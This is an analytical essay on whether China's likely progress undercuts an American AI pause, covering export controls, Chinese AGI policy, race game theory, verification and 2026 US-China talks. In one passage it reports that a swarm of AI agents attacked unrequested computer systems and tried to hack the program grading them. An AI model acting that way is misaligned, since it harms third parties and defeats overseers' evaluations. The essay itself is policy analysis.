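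If that is right, cutting off distillation would raise China's costs but not stop it. But reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power, which China lacks. So r could stay well below 1 even if distillation matters little, as long as the chip controls hold.

Open publication affects q differently. A pause can't take back methods that American researchers have already published, and it need not stop them from publishing more. If companies stopped large training runs but kept publishing better training methods, China could use those methods in its own runs, and r would rise. Chinese companies' model releases also help the United States track their progress. British and American testers assessed K3 within about a week of its release, so an American government could regularly check how close Chinese models were and end a pause early. This would stop working if Chinese companies began to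 keep their best models secret.

Theft is the worst case for a pause. Someone who steals the files of an American model gets all of its abilities at once, even if the company never released it. In the table, that sets g to zero and takes seven months off every pause the United States could take without falling behind. If China is as fast on its own as the United States (r = 1), that leaves no time for a pause. A pause would give companies time to improve their security, but it would also leave their best model exposed to theft for longer. Supporters of a long pause therefore have a strong reason to want the model secured first.

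### How long a pause the lead allows

People who think the race framing exaggerates China's position have good evidence. K3 did not match the best American models at hacking, despite its makers' claims, and China has about a ninth of America's computing power. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could grow to as much as nine months. If progress has sped up as much as Amodei says, each of those months also represents more capability than it did in 2024. Someone who believes that China has already caught up will overestimate q for a pause of six months or a year.

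The same evidence also supports people who fear a long pause, because a nine-month gap is still short. Even if China moved at a third of the American pace, it would reach the dangerous level in the table's example after about three and a half years. For a five-year American pause to end before China reached that level, China would have to move much more slowly than that, or the level would have to be much further away.

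Parrack argues that the United States can risk slowing down because its lead in chips matters more than its lead in months. As AI systems take over more of the research, a country with nine times China's computing power can run many more AI researchers and experiments, so it could speed up again quickly after a slowdown. Parrack acknowledges that this could fail if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. If American computing power were split equally among five companies, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a Chinese project with all of China's.

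The export controls might also fail, and a pause could make that more likely. American companies that had stopped training larger models would probably buy fewer chips, so Nvidia would have more reason to press for sales to China. Those sales would raise r just when the United States most needed it to be low. To pause alone, the United States would have to keep the controls in place despite that pressure.

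Nobody has measured r, because American companies have never paused while Chinese companies continued. Someone who thinks the table's three speeds are equally likely should set q at zero for a one-year pause, one-third for two years and two-thirds for three. Two-thirds is the break-even point from the earlier example. For a four-year pause, q is 1.

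## What is known of China's intentions

China's supply of chips limits how fast it could build a dangerous system during an American pause. Whether it would try depends on what its government and companies want. Many China specialists who have studied the public evidence doubt that Beijing is racing to AGI. But "China will" could be true without a race if somebody in China kept building more capable systems, and the heads of several Chinese companies have said publicly that they intend to.

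### State plans

Beijing's main AI policy aims to put the technology to use. The *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, targets over 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. Most of it deals with industry, farming, health, education and public services. Transformer points out that it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The South China Morning Post still saw larger ambitions in its emphasis on foundational capabilities. For example, the State Council wants breakthroughs in very large computing clusters, which would help anyone trying to build AGI.

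The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026 to set priorities through 2030, briefly mentions AGI. In Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, the government promises to encourage AI agents and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI." Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

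The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that the plan's mention of AGI takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and infers that the drafters probably don't understand what AGI would mean. One commenter objected that the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. A reply said that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, and that five-year plans set the top priorities and usually affect which officials get promoted.

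The government's work report for 2026, which covers a single year, left AGI out. Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, concludes that Beijing sees AGI as a longer-term goal that researchers may pursue while officials get economic value from other kinds of AI.

Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued." Other readers had nearly the opposite impression. In the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, and noted military language such as "storm heavily fortified positions." MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan pledges "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other fields. According to Janes, a defense publisher,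 the plan also makes "intelligentised" warfare a priority for the armed forces.

These impressions are compatible, because a government can be determined to lead in factory automation and autonomous weapons without expecting any single system to decide the contest. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing prioritizes broad adoption over an exclusive focus on the frontier. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to Transformer, and no country gained permanent dominance by getting electricity first.

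### The Chinese term for AGI

The plan may not refer to AGI in the American sense. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, combines the ordinary term for artificial intelligence with an adjective meaning "for general use." It is the usual translation of "artificial general intelligence," but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which handles many kinds of tasks rather than just one, such as recognizing faces.

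ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, published in April 2025, stages a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer points out that the Politburo, at the top of the Communist Party, stressed the development of 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence") in spring 2023, when ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to AGI. The Skeptic replies that *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, explained the term a couple of months later. Its article contrasted general-purpose AI with specialized AI and was about systems that can do multiple tasks, not systems that outthink people.

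This ambiguity is less reassuring than it first appears, because American companies also hope to reach AGI by making general-purpose models more capable. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. Human work includes AI research, so a system that met this definition could start the feedback loop on which the dominance doctrine depends.

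### Money and computing power

China's spending is better evidence of its intentions than the words its officials use. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, in support for AI over five years. ChinaTalk's Skeptic compares this $28 billion a year with the $100 billion a year that backers of Stargate, an American data center project, intended to spend. The Chinese money is also spread across the whole industry, including robotics and new materials. When the industry ministry included "AGI" in a funding round, it listed AGI alongside the metaverse, and the goal was to set up data centers with just 1,024 chips.

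The Believer replies that China would build bigger clusters if it had the chips. In that case, small clusters are evidence that American export controls work, but weak evidence of what Beijing wants. But the Skeptic cites an estimate that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. Their owners spread them across many small sites and left many of those sites underused. A government in a hurry would probably have put more of the chips in the same place.

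Transformer reported in 2026 that the Chinese government had still made no concerted move to centralize computing power. The new Five-Year Plan includes two steps that could lead to centralization. The first is a national network that pools capacity and sends jobs to data centers with room for them. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that this is a way to get more out of scarce chips, after local governments built data centers with little regard for demand. Such a network is poorly suited to training one huge model, which requires many closely connected chips, but the state could use it to find spare capacity.

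The second step is a set of feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Such clusters are closer to what a state AGI program would need, but they could also serve ordinary customers, and the studies don't commit anyone to building them.

For now the state steers companies mostly through incentives. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the forum, reports that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centers that use Chinese chips. Sun says the state is not telling companies to build particular models. What they build therefore depends a good deal on their own ambitions.

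### Companies and scientists

Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying, "Our destination is AGI." Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), said the company was researching superintelligence and wanted to "lead the world." Moonshot's Yang Zhilin called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University hosted a summit called AGI-Next, where Tang and Yang spoke alongside researchers from Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

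Alibaba has put the most money behind such statements. In early 2025 it committed over 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, to cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than its total capital spending in the previous decade. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the ultimate goal was AGI, which could create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of global GDP. In a speech that September, Wu called AGI only a starting point and presented a roadmap to superintelligence in which AI first learns from people, then acts on its own to assist them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. He also promised to spend more than the 380 billion yuan.

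That October, NBC News reported that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence." Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not obviously racing, at least in public, and cite the NBC report for comparison.

Alibaba's plan still came to only about $17.5 billion a year, while in 2024 Amazon spent $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion. Talk of AGI can also be marketing. Zilan Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that mocks the hype by advertising itself as "all about bubbles." A chief executive who wants investors or customers has a reason to promise AGI. Liang had less to gain from exaggerating, because at the time of ChinaTalk's debate DeepSeek got all its funding from its parent company.

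Chinese scientists are divided over AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that making language models larger will lead to AGI. Zhu and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, argue that a true AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world. But Gao Wen, who heads a large state-backed laboratory and once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak to strong AI. Gao called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition."

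Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, found that most of Beijing's influential advisers considered today's methods a promising step toward AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. If leaders believe this, they have little reason to commit the country's scarce chips to one enormous training run. But the advice could change if those methods keep improving.

### Safety rules

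China regulates AI more strictly than the United States in some respects. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie, in March 2023, but had to wait months for new rules and a license before offering it to the public. Some companies still need several months to complete the process. ChinaTalk's Skeptic takes this as evidence that Beijing will accept delays for the sake of control and social stability.

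The rules behind those delays cover services offered to the public in China. They exempt companies and institutes that don't offer their models to that public, so a company could train a dangerous system and use it for its own research without a license. The government has been working on a broader AI law since 2023. In the Five-Year Plan it promises better laws, stronger security assessments and risk management over the whole life of an AI system, but these promises don't yet bind developers.

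The newest safety document goes further in what it discusses. On September 14, 2026, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the third version of its risk framework, prepared under the guidance of the internet regulator (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI is beginning to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. One of its five principles is about preventing loss of control, and it includes safety guidelines for research and development as well as for products.

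The framework is guidance that companies have no legal duty to follow. In an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, described it as a yardstick that regulators can use to measure a company. That gives companies a reason to comply, since Chinese regulators have punished technology companies severely before. But the framework also makes innovation and development the first priority, so it could be used to argue both for and against stopping a large training run.

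Concern about recursive self-improvement also suggests that the officials who voice it no longer think of AI as just another general-purpose technology like electricity. As ChinaTalk's Believer argues, people who fear the dangers of AGI must think AGI is possible. That belief could lead Beijing to hold back or to try to build AGI first.

### What the public evidence can show

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the best-known case against the race story, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). His article with Loke sets out similar evidence. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target and want AI to help the economy move beyond low-cost exports. There is no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.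 In February 2025, with government support, Chinese experts launched a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say there is a race to AGI, but it is among American companies.

ChinaTalk also judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government. It added that China is not a single actor, since some founders dream of AGI while policymakers want practical results. It could signal a change if the government or major investors radically centralized resources and the tone of their public statements also shifted.

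Since then, China's latest Five-Year Plan has mentioned AGI and used forceful language about competition. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and Asia Society reports that its valuation depends partly on an expectation of long-term state support. But taking a stake in one company is a much smaller step than centralizing the country's chips. The evidence still favors Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the government, though less clearly than when he wrote.

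Public documents are weak evidence against a secret program. The Soviet Union, for example, hid a large biological weapons program for years after signing a treaty that banned such programs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing has a secret AGI program. Beijing's public plans would certainly not mention a program that didn't exist, but there is perhaps a 95% chance that they would also leave out one that did. Reading the plans and finding no mention of a program should therefore lower this person's estimate only to about 19%.

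The absence of a huge cluster is better evidence, because a program would need many chips, and suppliers, satellite images or the companies that lost those chips might reveal it. If outsiders would miss such a program 40 percent of the time, finding no sign of one should lower the credence that it exists from 0.2 to about 0.09. One hint of secrecy is a Reuters report, cited by Amadori and colleagues, that China told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States because of security concerns. But Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

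China's intentions can also change before a five-year plan ends. Premier Li Keqiang courted Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, in 2013, but regulators later targeted the company in a crackdown on the technology industry. By early 2025 Xi was meeting technology executives again, and state media were praising the private sector. Investors can change their minds too. Allen Zhu, a prominent Chinese venture capitalist, dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional," then said about a year later that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI." Chinese leaders might shift just as quickly if they saw an American system begin to improve itself.

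That matters for W as well. There is little public evidence about what Beijing would do with a decisive strategic advantage, and a government that doesn't expect to have one has no reason to plan for it. Its modest aims for AI today are therefore poor evidence that its aims would stay modest if a Chinese company gave it such an advantage.

A Chinese company could build the dangerous system without any state plan to race. American laboratories reached the frontier through commercial competition, and Chinese companies compete with each other too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that during a three-year American pause China would build the system with probability 0.9 if the state pushed for it and 0.4 if the state left the matter to companies. With a 20 percent chance of a state push, the overall probability that China would build it, q, is 0.5. If Ó hÉigeartaigh convinced someone that there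 would certainly be no push, q would fall only to 0.4. If the discovery of a state project made a push certain, q would rise to 0.9, well above the break-even point of two-thirds.

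## How each side's choice depends on the other's

An American pause would partly determine whether China builds a dangerous system in the meantime. If Chinese leaders mainly fear American domination, a pause gives them less to fear, and they might slow down too. But they might speed up if they mainly want to overtake the United States, because a pause would be their best chance to do so. American statements also matter, because Chinese leaders deciding whether to join a pause have to guess whether the United States would keep to it.

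So analysts must estimate the continuation probability, q, separately for each policy. Suppose China would continue with probability 0.7 if Congress banned large training runs unconditionally, but with probability 0.3 if the ban would lapse as soon as inspectors found a forbidden run in China. With the risks used earlier, the unconditional ban raises the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 15.5 percent, while the conditional ban lowers it to about 9.5 percent.

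### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

People who favor racing often describe the contest as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. So both race, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. In a *trust game*, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

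Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and argue that the real contest is a trust game. The table shows what each country gets, in arbitrary units.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 5 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is better either way. In the trust game, racing is still better if the rival races. But if the rival holds back, the country gets 3 by racing and 5 by holding back.

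To turn one game into the other, the paper first lowers the payoffs from racing, because racing risks catastrophe and a lead might not bring domination. It then raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate could limit the dangers of AI and perhaps of war.

The conclusion depends on that last change. Without it, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races, and a country whose rival races does worse by holding back. Someone could therefore accept everything the paper says about catastrophe and the limits of a lead but still favor racing because they expect little from cooperation.

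If the rival races with probability q, then in the trust game holding back is worth 5(1 − q) and racing is worth 3(1 − q) + q. Holding back is better when q is below two-thirds. The earlier example has the same break-even point only by coincidence. If mutual restraint were worth 4 instead of 5, q would have to be below one-half. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to read much into the payoffs beyond their order, so neither fraction is an estimate. But any payoffs ordered as in a trust game give some threshold below which holding back is better, while in a prisoner's dilemma racing is better at every value of q.

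Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a conditional pause can change what China should do. Suppose the United States would restart as soon as it noticed that China had continued. By continuing, China would get 4 for the fraction f of the contest before the restart and 2 for the rest, an average of 2 + 2f. That is less than the 3 it gets from restraint if f is below one-half, so China should hold back if the United States would notice and restart before the contest was half over. This reasoning fails if a lead of a few months is decisive, because the United States would then restart too late.

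### Four worlds

The first formal model of such a race was "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As Roussel and colleagues describe it, competitors neglect safety in order to win, and knowing too much about a rival's progress makes this worse. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in "The Manhattan Trap" that the contest is a trust game, because a race increases the risks of great-power war and of losing control of AI so much that only mutual restraint makes strategic sense. In "A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence," a RAND paper, Lisa Abraham and two colleagues cover both possibilities in one model. The model includes states' beliefs about costs and timing, and the returns they earn before anyone reaches AGI. A state that holds back gives up some of those returns, which makes restraint less attractive than it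 looks in a simple payoff table.

Roussel and colleagues add a choice between racing and a moratorium, and they let a catastrophe cost more than winning is worth. (Dung is also one of the authors, so the two papers are not independent.) In their model a leader and a laggard each decide once whether to race or pause. Four variables determine what they should do:

- the capability gap, or how far ahead the leader is
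- the winner's advantage, W
- the cost of catastrophe, C
- technological uncertainty, or how unsure everyone is about what building superintelligence would take

This comparison assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if a state that raced wins and no risk if a state that paused wins. The 15 percent is a reasonable choice based on surveys that disagree with each other, but nobody measured it. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes such as extinction or a permanent loss of control. In an older survey, the estimated risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent.

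Cutting corners also makes a state faster. In the paper's lower-uncertainty example, a state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5. If the two are evenly matched, the state that pauses still wins 18 percent of the time, so a "pause" in this model is closer to slow, careful development than to a full stop.

The paper then sorts the possible contests into four "worlds":

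- **Safe harmony.** Both states pause, and this is the only stable outcome.
- **Preemption.** Both states race, and this is the only stable outcome. The prisoner's dilemma is one case of it.
- **Trust.** Both states will pause if they expect the other to pause, and both will race if they expect the other to race.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway. The laggard races to overtake it.

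The paper's formulas show which values of C produce each world. The table uses the lower level of uncertainty and sets W at 1. "Leader's chance" is the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Leader's chance | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | C below 2.6 | 2.6 to 4.9 | never | above 4.9 |
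| 0.9 | C below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

In every row, both states would do better if both paused than if both raced, because each would have the same chance of winning either way and pausing together would rule out the catastrophe. The rows differ in whether each state would keep to the pause.

A higher C or a lower W moves the two states toward harmony. If W is 0.3 and the states are evenly matched, preemption disappears and harmony begins at a C of about 2. Uncertainty about what it takes to win also helps, because it reduces the advantage of cutting corners. For evenly matched states, doubling this uncertainty lowers the C at which harmony begins from 8.9 to 2.2.

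As the lead grows, the leader has less to fear from pausing, so harmony requires a smaller C. But the laggard also gains more by racing while the leader pauses, so trust gives way to subversion once the leader's chance reaches about 0.79, just below the 0.8 used for the United States earlier. The paper says preemption dominates near parity, but by its own formulas the range of C that produces preemption is widest when the leader's chance is about 0.79, where the range reaches 3.1.

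The claim that "China will" is true in the preemption and subversion worlds, because China's best choice there is to keep developing AI even if the United States pauses. In the trust world it might be true, but only if China expects the United States to race.

### What the model leaves out

Each state in the model decides only once, so the model excludes a conditional pause, in which a state stops, watches what the other does and then restarts. The race also ends when one state succeeds, although the other might still build its own dangerous system. Roussel and colleagues list both limits and several others. For example, they treat each country as a single actor, even though an American president has to consider elections. They also leave out the middle option of continuing to develop AI with more attention to safety, which they expect would be the best choice only in very specific circumstances.

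The 15 percent figure is also a problem because the formulas use it to set both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it gains. If it rises to 30 percent, an evenly matched pair needs a C above 21 to reach harmony, instead of 8.9. Few people would expect doubling the danger to make a stable pause harder to reach, and it does so only because the model also makes the more dangerous race faster.

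Roussel and colleagues concede that the strategic space for a moratorium "currently appears limited," but they think it is growing because people increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite the 2023 pause letter, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the new government institutes for AI safety. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, but a mutual pause would be stable only if Chinese leaders also believed that C was high.

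### A race that both sides expect

In a trust game, two countries can end up racing although neither wanted to. With the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose Washington and Beijing each think there is a 50 percent chance that the other will race. Both should hold back. Then an American official gives a speech about winning, and Beijing raises its estimate to 75 percent, which is above the two-thirds threshold, so it starts a large project. Washington sees the project, raises its own estimate and races as well. Each country now gets 1 instead of 5, and each can cite the other's behavior as proof that it was right to race.

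Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A country that races may convince its rival that only racing can prevent domination and, wrongly, that mutual restraint was never possible. They are more confident that racing changes how a rival perceives its incentives than that it changes the incentives themselves.

This criticism of the race framing works only if the contest is something like a trust game. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would have raced whatever Americans said, so American rhetoric did no harm. People who blame that rhetoric for the race and people who say "China will" often disagree about which game the countries are playing, and quoting more speeches will not settle that. China's government may also pay more attention to American data centers than to American speeches, in which case softer language would change little while the United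 States kept building them.

Some Chinese commentators make the same argument about Americans. After several American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua told the state-run Global Times that no company would really slow down, and that each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes several experts who say this and none who disagree, as one would expect from that newspaper. But if Chinese officials believe it too, Beijing has its own version of "if we don't, they will," and the United States would have to disprove it before China joined a pause.

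### When someone proposes a mutual pause

In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander complains that opponents answer even a proposal for a mutual pause as if it were unilateral. A supporter suggests that America negotiate a pause with China that both sides could check and enforce. The opponent replies that America can't pause unilaterally because China would destroy it. The supporter keeps explaining that the pause would bind both countries, and gets the same answer each time.

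The supporter keeps offering the opponent better objections, but the opponent never takes them up. China might refuse to pause, or it might sign and cheat. A pause might also do too much harm, either through lost benefits or by becoming a permanent ban. Alexander says almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and quotes three advocates as evidence. The activist group PauseAI asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants enough major powers to say they are willing to stop that no country would fall behind by agreeing. David Krueger wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then everyone else.

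"China will build it anyway" fails as an objection to a mutual pause because it compares the proposal with the wrong alternative. If China refuses, no pause begins, and the United States carries on as before. The objection then describes what happens when negotiations fail, and in that case Americans lose little beyond the time they spent negotiating.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that China accepts the agreement and, if it does, a 20 percent chance that it secretly builds the system anyway. Given the risks above, an agreement would lower the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to 8 percent. Making the offer lowers the risk to 12.9 percent on average, even though China will probably say no. But if the chance of China secretly building the system were 90 percent, an agreement would raise the risk to 18.5 percent, and the United States would do better not to sign.

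The opponent Alexander describes is a caricature, and a more careful one could defend the change of subject. American activists can pressure Congress but not the Chinese Communist Party, so a movement that seeks a treaty might end up with only an American law. Krueger's sequence also starts with the companies, and he says he focuses on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down. An opponent can reasonably ask what would happen if the sequence stopped halfway. If the companies' promises are conditional, they would lapse at that point. An opponent who doubts that they would lapse should say so, because that is a different objection from "China won't stop."

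Alexander's supporter also argues that China has the stronger incentive to pause because it is losing. The model by Roussel and colleagues implies the opposite. If its rival pauses, a state that is evenly matched should join once C passes 1.6, but a laggard with a one-in-ten chance of winning should join only once C passes 3.7. This is because a paused contest in the model still ends with a winner, usually the leader. If a pause stopped the contest altogether, a country that expected to lose would gain years of safety from its rival, and the supporter could well be right. Chinese negotiators would therefore care a great deal about how a pause ends.

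### What inspectors could check

Advocates of a mutual pause propose *verification* to address the fear of cheating, which means getting reliable information about whether the other side is keeping its promises. Training the most capable models still takes very large computing clusters, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think are relatively easy to monitor. Alexander's supporter proposes that each country monitor the other's data centers, and says this would be less intrusive than the nuclear inspections countries have accepted in the past.

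Research on better algorithms is much harder to detect, since it needs fewer chips. As algorithms improve, a dangerous system may need less hardware, and a cheater could hide it more easily. Inspectors who could verify a pause for two years might therefore be unable to do so for ten. Inspections can also expose a country's secrets, so researchers are looking for ways to check a rival's compliance that reveal as little else as possible.

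Detecting a violation is useful only if it leads to a response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement that would change a major power's mind. The threat to resume development is simpler, and the United States would lose little by carrying it out, so China has good reason to believe it. But it deters China only if China would rather have no race than one in which both countries compete.

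Hendrycks and colleagues proposed deterrence by sabotage, in which each government threatens to attack the other's AI project if it goes too far. This could make a rival less likely to race, even without a treaty. But it works only if both governments already believe the other would carry out the threat, and a government that doesn't understand the threat could start a war.

### Autumn 2026

The American debate in the autumn of 2026 is the nearest thing to a test of whether China would reciprocate, and it began badly. In early September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a Breitbart event that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)). On September 9, China's commerce ministry called American accusations of distillation groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. In the same statement,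 the ministry said that the two presidents had already agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI and that China was willing to take part constructively (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had opposed a pause in 2023 because, he explained, the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much, and studying them would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI was playing a growing role in building the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

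His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that someone can check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
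3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei insists that pacing does not mean halting, but it is still a pause in the broad sense used here because companies would deliberately slow down. The second step is unilateral with respect to China, and the third is mutual. According to Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), Amodei would limit any slowdown by the democracies to what preserves their lead. He also wanted tighter export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, and predicted that such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years," as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

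When Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, President Trump disagreed. He told reporters the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang (2026), *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He allowed that some guardrails might be possible, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces." By Monday he was calling efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and saying that he was a sufficient guardrail himself (Associated Press (2026), *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

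House Speaker Mike Johnson said on the same Sunday that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy (2026), *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). On Tuesday he ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters (2026), *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, and the last step of his plan was an agreement with China, so the exchange comes close to Alexander's dialogue. But in Tuesday's remarks Johnson also favored independent auditors and expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another." Besides a moratorium, he rejected only an international agency to regulate AI.

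Bessent's position changed the most. He still said it was important to stay ahead of China, but by September 16 he was open to discussing shared risks in talks with Chinese officials that weekend (Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*).

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei by saying that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interest. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also reports that a Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook." Neither reply addressed whether China would slow down if the United States did.

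Xi visited the White House later that month. Axios reported that the two governments then agreed to a dialogue on what they called "super intelligence," and that the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. In early October, Washington was still preparing to propose an emergency notification system, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). In November, Bessent said that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

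Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident hotline and proposed American legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. So a leading advocate of slowing down still accepts "China will" as an argument against stopping.

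### Whether China would reciprocate

People who doubt that China would reciprocate can point out that three months of talks produced no promise to slow down. After Trump rejected a slowdown, Chinese officials also did not offer to accept one if the Americans did. Such an offer would have carried little risk, since Trump was unlikely to agree, and it would have made China look like the responsible power. A government that badly wanted a mutual pause would probably have made the offer.

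But nobody in the US government offered China a mutual slowdown, so China never refused one. The plan its foreign ministry criticized came from a private citizen, and it combined future cooperation with measures to put China further behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the most advanced computing power (quoted by ABC News). Chinese officials would probably have objected to such a package whether or not they would accept a fairer one, so their objection is weak evidence about what q would be under a real agreement. That autumn, the clearest refusal to slow down came from the American president, and Beijing could cite it as evidence that the United States would not reciprocate.

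China joined the dialogue it was offered. Joining did not require China to give up any capability, so it is weak evidence that China would accept an agreement that required sacrifices. It is stronger evidence against the view that Beijing will not discuss the dangers of AI with Washington at all. Exchanging test methods could give the two governments some practice at the kind of checking a pause would need.

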